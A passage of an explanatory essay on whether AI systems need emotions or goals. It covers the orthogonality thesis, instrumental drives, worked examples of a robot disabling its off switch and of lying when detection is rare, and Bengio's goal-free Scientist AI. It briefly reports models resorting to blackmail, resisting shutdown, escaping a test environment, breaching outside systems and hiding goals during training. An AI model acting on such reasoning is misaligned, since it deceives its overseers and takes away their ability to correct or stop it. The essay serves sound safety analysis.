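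Six patients is a small group, and they weren't emotionless. In another experiment, people with similar damage angrily rejected unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did. Cima and colleagues pointed out that psychopaths lack many of the same social emotions but didn't give the same unusual answers, so a lack of guilt or empathy may not be the whole explanation.

Later research found a problem that would matter more in everyday life. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that these patients judge actions mainly by their outcomes and tend to ignore what people intended. As a result, they judge a failed poisoning too leniently and an accident too harshly. An emotionless machine need not make this mistake, because a programmer could tell it to consider intentions, and language models learn about intentions from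 text.

### Would it be ruthless?

Caring is a more serious problem for a machine that pursues its own goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes predicts that a superintelligent system of this kind would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped it, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for whatever actions score best. A harmless-sounding aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes "make it as likely as possible that the human is happy", and forcibly drugging the human might do that. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

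A simple calculation shows how the rule about lying could change. Suppose a lie gains a system 10 points, and its trainers take away 50 whenever they detect one. If they detect one lie in ten, the average value of lying is

$$10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 5$$

so the system learns to lie. A person who feels guilty pays a further price for every lie, whether or not anyone finds out. If that price is 15, lying is worth −10 and the person tells the truth. Byrnes thinks evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine equivalent ones.

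Byrnes bases this partly on the experience of researchers who built such algorithms in the 2010s and often saw them exploit loopholes. That experience is good evidence about systems that had a single score to maximise and knew almost nothing about people, but weaker evidence about a system that starts with detailed knowledge of human life and a trained reluctance to do harm. Byrnes agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless by default, because they imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless either. The disagreement is about whether they would stay that way as they learned to pursue goals far beyond anything people have done.

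One commenter on the essay thought it might, because developers could keep training a model's character while it learned new things, and the model could interpret its experiences in light of the values it already had. People do something similar when they notice that working hard towards a promotion is making them neglect their children. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs". Byrnes replied that the niceness would fade as the system learned less from human text and more from testing its own ideas.

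Another commenter doubted that imitating people was so reassuring, given how much ruthlessness there is in history. Human text describes blackmail as well as kindness. Models seem to inherit some restraint from people, but not enough to rely on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred formatting data to defrauding elderly people, but an early version sometimes resorted to blackmail.

Researchers could test Byrnes's prediction by giving a well-behaved model a long series of new tasks in which small acts of dishonesty help it succeed, and checking whether it also becomes less honest elsewhere. They could then repeat the experiment with regular character training. If the training stopped the decline in honesty however long the experiment ran, that would be evidence against the prediction.

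### Duty without sympathy

Byrnes assumes that a machine needs something like social instincts to care about people. The philosopher David Hume would have agreed that caring takes more than knowledge. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason "the slave of the passions", arguing that we use it to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but that it can't make us want anything. On this view, a machine could know every fact about human suffering and have no desire to prevent it.

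Immanuel Kant thought a person could help others without feeling sympathy for them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a kind man whose grief has destroyed his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought people could discover such duties by reasoning. For example, someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it relies on other people keeping their promises. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the borrower wouldn't get the loan. Working this out takes no sympathy, so a machine could do it.

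Hume would reply that the machine might reach this conclusion and still make the false promise. The evidence on psychopathy seems to favour Hume, because psychopathic people can often identify the right action without being moved to do it. The professor with auto-activation deficit gives Kant some support, since he still got up to eat out of a sense of duty, though he had been conscientious for decades before his strokes.

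In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett defended Kant by pointing to autistic people. Many have trouble working out what others feel but take their moral obligations very seriously, which suggests that concern for others can rest on reasons. However, someone who can't read a friend's face may still be upset to learn that the friend is in pain. Such people may have difficulty with cognitive empathy but plenty of affective empathy, so their concern may come from feeling after all.

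Hume's and Kant's views would require similar work from an engineer. Hume counted calm, settled preferences such as kindness to children among the passions, even when a person hardly feels them. A machine could have a standing preference for people's welfare without feeling anything. A machine built on Kant's view would need a standing tendency to act on its moral conclusions. In both cases, someone has to make the machine act on what it knows, and the calculation about lying shows why that is difficult.

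### An assistant in a care home

Suppose a care home uses an assistant that has no emotions or equivalent of them. It could tell from a resident's messages that he is lonely, predict that he would rather hear from his daughter than from a machine, and help him write to her. It could also explain why reading his letters would be wrong. It might miss his loneliness if he hid it behind jokes, but better training could fix that failure of understanding.

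It would still lack a reason of its own to do anything about his loneliness. His sadness wouldn't interrupt its work on the laundry schedule, and deceiving him wouldn't trouble it. Training could supply a substitute for both reactions. Developers could reward the assistant for putting signs of distress ahead of other tasks, for checking on residents unasked and for telling the truth when a lie would be easier. An assistant trained this way would have a state with some of the same effects as concern, whether or not it felt anything.

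But developers can reward only the kindness they observe. An assistant that cares about the residents and one that only wants to look caring would get the same rewards if the second neglected people only when no one would notice. Developers also can't tell from training whether the assistant feels anything for the resident. That may not matter to him if he wants help reaching his daughter, but it might if he wants someone to grieve with him.

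## Can goals be separated from capability?

However well the care-home assistant understood people, its developers would still have to decide what it should aim for. They could try to give it a good goal, or try to build it with no goals at all. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, so an assistant that knows how to comfort a lonely man could use the same knowledge to rob him. Building an assistant with no goals depends on a separate claim, that a system can be intelligent without having any. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if every intelligent system must have a goal, just as a car can be any colour but must have one.

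### One world model, two opposite goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom pictures intelligence on one axis and final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. An agent could be at almost any point on the graph. By intelligence, he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of calculating digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom expects such goals to be easier to build into a machine than human-like ones. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that developers could easily give a machine the particular goal they wanted.

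Decision theory offers a simple reason to believe it. An agent can score each action $a$ by adding up its possible outcomes $o$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

$P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and the utility $U(o)$ is how much that outcome counts for or against the action. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The world model supplies $P$ and the goal supplies $U$, so a designer can replace $U$ without changing $P$.

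Suppose the lonely resident has a daughter who may visit this weekend. One assistant assigns +10 to a visit and −10 to no visit. A second assistant has the same world model but works for a swindler who wants the man isolated, so its utilities are reversed. If writing to his daughter gives a 0.7 probability of a visit, helping him write scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 for the first assistant.

| Action | Chance of a visit | Score if a visit is good | Score if a visit is bad |
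|---|---|---|---|
| Help him write to his daughter | 70% | 4 | −4 |
| Put on a film | 20% | −6 | 6 |
| Tell him she is too busy | 5% | −9 | 9 |

The first assistant helps with the letter, and the second tells him that his daughter is too busy. They know exactly the same things.

More knowledge wouldn't make the two assistants agree. Suppose both learn that the daughter has moved house. A letter now has only a 2% chance of leading to a visit, but a text message has a 90% chance. The first assistant sends a text, which scores 8. The second helps him write a letter, because that now scores 9.6 and the lie still scores 9. Switching from the lie to the letter makes the second assistant better at keeping him alone, though anyone watching would think it had become kinder.

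Swapping goals is harder in a machine that can't foresee where each action will lead. Such a machine relies on a value function, whose estimates depend on the goal. In the table, the best available score is 4 under one goal and 9 under the other, so a designer can't get the new value function by reversing the sign of the old one. The machine would have to learn the new function, although everything it knew about the daughter would still be true.

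### Would a wiser machine want better things?

Some philosophers think there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. If they are right, the swindler's assistant couldn't keep its goal if its intelligence grew without limit. The corner of Bostrom's graph with the highest intelligence and the worst goals would be empty.

Bostrom can appeal to Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but he points out that his thesis doesn't need it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them. A machine might also plan superbly yet be unable to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference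 irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his suffering fell on Tuesdays.

This reply protects the thesis by defining intelligence narrowly. A moral realist can object that a machine able to discover new physics should also be able to discover that cruelty is wrong, and that a failure only in ethics would need explaining. The objection seems fair, but the realist also has to show that the discovery would change what the machine does. People with psychopathy can often tell that an action is wrong and do it anyway. The realist's claim also concerns *full* understanding, so a machine could do a lot of damage before reaching it.

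Bostrom accepts that a very simple system has no room for a very complicated goal, and that a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These are extreme cases, but more combinations of intelligence and goal fail if the machine has to learn from its own experience. A robot whose only goal is to sit in a dark cupboard will never find out much about the world. The orthogonality thesis still holds, because someone could make the robot brilliant by copying a finished world model into it, but the robot couldn't have become brilliant by pursuing its own goal.

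### Goals inside a trained network

The formula has a separate place for the goal, but a language model contains no $U$ that a designer could replace. Pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the same weights, so a model may learn goals along with facts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Rewarding it for answers that people approve of then adds pressure to influence people. The paper calls the result "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may not be able to detect in what the model writes.

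In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a model's skills and aims can be hard to separate. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class, the model learned to write the same flawed code without becoming hostile. If a model's aims were stored separately from its skills, training it to write flawed code would not have changed them.

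The result is also evidence for the orthogonality thesis. The model's aims, or at least the aims it expressed, became much worse, but it could still write code and hold a conversation. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" similarly made blackmail more common without teaching the model any new facts. Developers can evidently change a trained network's aims while leaving most of its abilities intact. Changing one aim without disturbing others is much harder, as is finding out which aims the network has.

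### How a robot could resist shutdown without fear

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that choosing a harmless goal for a machine isn't enough to make it safe. Machines with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. These are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom considers the word unhelpful, because most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

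Stuart Russell illustrates this reasoning with a coffee-fetching robot. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for every other outcome. Its designers have given it no points for staying switched on.

1. The robot's world model predicts that it will deliver the coffee 95% of the time if it stays on, and never if someone switches it off.
2. The model also predicts a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way.
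3. Going straight for the coffee therefore scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.
4. The robot could disable its off switch first. That takes time and lowers its chance of success to 94%, but then nobody can stop it, so the plan scores 0.94.
5. The robot takes the plan with the higher score and disables the switch.

The robot resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, not because it fears death. Its resistance is much narrower than an animal's. Once it has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on, and it would have no reason to resist at all if an identical robot were waiting to take over. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself, which might try hard to preserve its goal but do very little to preserve any particular copy.

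The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. If the chance of an interruption were below about 1%, the delay from disabling the switch would outweigh the benefit, and the robot would leave it alone. The robot would also leave the switch alone if it couldn't reach it or if its world model didn't include one, which is why an ordinary coffee machine is safe.

Designers can also change the scores. In the online debate where Russell brought up the robot, LeCun replied that sensible designers would build safeguards into the objective and add more if the machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way. A penalty of 1 for touching the switch would lower that plan's score to −0.06. But the robot might instead lock the kitchen door behind it, which the penalty doesn't cover. Adding safeguards later is also a problem, because a robot that expects its designers to change its objective can predict that it will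 deliver less coffee afterwards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers protecting its present goals to be, in a sense, an even more basic instrumental goal for a machine than survival.

Another possibility is to give the robot some credit for being off. Suppose it scores $s$ whenever it ends up switched off, whoever presses the switch. Going straight for the coffee now scores

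$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times s = 0.76 + 0.2s$$

If $s$ is between 0.90 and 0.95, this is the robot's best plan, and the robot neither protects the switch nor presses it. Below 0.90, the robot disables the switch as before. Above 0.95, it does best by switching itself off at once. The range is narrow, and the designers can't find it without knowing the robot's own estimates of its chances.

Russell's preferred solution is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. He analysed this idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the robot assigns a 20% chance that fetching the coffee would do harm worth −5, perhaps because a doctor has told the customer to avoid it. Fetching it regardless scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. If a well-informed person will switch the robot off in exactly the harmful cases, leaving the switch alone scores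 0.8, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that the coffee is harmless, or if it judges that the person with the switch often makes mistakes.

Today's models don't list every plan and take the one with the highest score, so we can't directly infer from the argument what they will do. Still, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished work, which is when the coffee robot would resist too. The models may have resisted because shutdown would prevent them from finishing, or because they were imitating the many stories in which machines refuse to be switched off. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had recklessly pursued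 the exercises they were set, and found no evidence of other goals. An AI system can therefore do harm by persisting with a task, even if it has no drive to survive.

### Tools that only answer

A system with no goal of its own would have nothing to protect. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people who worried about advanced AI had overlooked this kind of system. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*, which would carry out the best plan itself. In the care-home example, a tool would print the table of actions and scores and then stop.

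Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end seems to require that an intelligent system have an end in view, but that end can be somebody else's. A travel agent can plan a superb holiday that she has no wish to go on. She does want to be paid, but a route planner doesn't need even that motive, because it runs whenever someone presses the button. Unlike Hawkins's map, it ranks the routes to the driver's destination, but it has no preference once it has finished.

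The essay *Tools want to become agents* describes one way a tool could become an agent. Suppose the manager of the care home asks a tool for the best way to keep the residents company with the resources available. The tool is probably the cleverest of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could honestly recommend this without wanting anything, so the "want" in the title is a figure of speech. The manager can still refuse, but a manager who always accepts the tool's advice has little effect on decisions beyond delaying them.

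Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, made a broader case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that an agent is worth more money than a tool because it doesn't have to wait for people. If a programming job takes 1,000 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. He also argued that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, so a system that can act and learn from the results will be more intelligent as well as more useful. Even answering a question involves choosing what to read or calculate next, which is close to Byrnes's point about choosing the next thought.

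The half about money has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. It also argues that models become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

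The half about intelligence is harder to judge. A company can use the same pretrained model in a tool or an agent, so agents may depend on a large predictor that learned without needing to act. But a good predictor of existing text can't choose an experiment and learn from the result, and nobody has yet written down the answers to many scientific questions.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed the most detailed design for an intelligent system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, which are the actions open to a system. The design would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. A system is goal-directed in this sense if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed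 because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs by probability alone is not, but it would have a preference if its designers made cats count for twice as much.

By that definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't goal-directed either. But it predicts what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. The *Scientist AI* that Bengio's group proposes would estimate what is true. The version in the 2026 paper has three stages:

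1. A program labels the training text by source. "The noodles are excellent" becomes "Ana wrote that the noodles are excellent". Only measurements, computer calculations and proofs go in as plain facts.
2. A neural network called the *Predictor* learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given all this evidence and some starting assumptions. It has to explain why Ana wrote her review, and one possible explanation is that the noodles are excellent. For harder questions, another component, the *Explainer*, proposes hidden facts that might affect the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and averages over them.
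3. Ordinary code that people can inspect decides what to do with the answer. A guardrail withholds it if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of some specified harm.

Suppose a neighbour tells Ana that the noodle restaurant has closed for good. A hidden fact that matters is whether the neighbour is careful about such things. If there is an 80% chance that he is, and the restaurant has closed with a probability of 90% if he is careful and 40% if he isn't, then

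$$P(\text{closed}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

The Predictor should also arrive at 80% when it answers directly. Training penalises it for estimates that don't fit together.

The main protection against hidden goals is a rule that Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Developers must never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of what its answers cause. Suppose it publishes a forecast that the restaurant has a 90% chance of closing, and the restaurant closes because the forecast kept customers away. Rewarding the Predictor for being right would train it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Under the rule, developers can add the closure to the data for a later round of training, as one more event to explain, but they can't reward the Predictor for having forecast it.

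The rule removes an obvious reason for the Predictor to steer the world, but training could still produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely that is. They sort all the possible Predictors into groups with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training could multiply that share. Then

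$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

For example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the chatbot can do severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be

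$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A single flaw in the Predictor, such as underestimating risk whenever the chatbot's tone is soothing, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Such a flaw would have to be rare too, and nobody has shown that it would be.

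The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones. The search could refute the claim that $R$ is small by turning up many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that contain the Predictor.

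LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is too strong. Within the framework, more accurate estimates leave less room for deception. But the rule against learning from consequences may limit the AI's capability, because it excludes the kind of learning that Gwern expects to make agents more intelligent.

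### What LawZero and others have built or measured

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would block risky actions by other companies' models. The July 2026 paper lists what the labelling program must do but doesn't include a finished method. This gap is serious because someone's opinion could be wrongly labelled as fact.

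In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether ordinary models already have the consistency that Scientist AI is supposed to learn. Seven models read short records, such as a list of a news source's past successes and failures. Each model estimated the probability of a claim directly. In separate conversations, it estimated the quantities needed to calculate that probability, such as the chance that the source was careful. The direct answers differed from the probabilities calculated from these estimates by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

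The other five models were less consistent. Four of the seven had inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. Thinking for longer didn't seem to help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900 and still had consistent trouble with a few items. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, so a gap is a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer.

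These results are encouraging for building Scientist AI, since models without special training come close to one property it needs. But they aren't evidence that a consistent model lacks goals, because the swindler's assistant would also benefit from probabilities that add up.

LawZero has also studied whether language models can detect interference with their own internal activity. Its researchers disturbed the activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause a similar disturbance, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training. If it had hidden goals, it could then behave well until training was over.

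### Putting the goals back in

Today's training methods mix goals with knowledge, which the formula keeps completely separate. Scientist AI is an attempt to restore that separation during training. Even if it succeeds, a user could build it into a system with goals, perhaps by accident, as Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025. A short program could query the Predictor for the next action of an agent with a certain goal, carry out that action, add the result to the Predictor's input and repeat.

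Suppose the swindler uses such a program to ask the Predictor what someone who wanted to keep the old man isolated would do next. The Predictor answers as accurately as it can, and nothing inside it favours isolating him. But if the accurate answer is that such a person would first switch off the care home's monitoring, the program switches it off. This is the coffee robot's reasoning again, although the Predictor has no goal and the program only repeats a question and carries out the answers. The guardrail might block this step if the swindler hasn't removed it.

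An honest developer could use the same arrangement for good purposes. When Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that agents will outcompete Scientist AI, they reply that the surrounding code can search, run calculations and use other tools, so the whole system can be active while the Predictor isn't. The goals would then be written in code that people can read and change, instead of being spread through billions of weights, which would be an improvement on today's agents. If the care home's managers found that the system was keeping residents company by discouraging them from going out, they could look up the goal and correct it.

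They would still have to write that goal down. Code meant to keep the residents company has to recognise company when it happens, the problem Byrnes raised about the Judge. The code could query the Predictor about whether a resident has company, but someone still has to decide whether an evening with a chatbot counts. If the system chooses its own searches, it also needs a basis for preferring one to another. Bengio and colleagues suggest that any part that learns to choose searches should aim to improve the Predictor's accuracy. That aim is close to curiosity, so even this design would probably need one drive.
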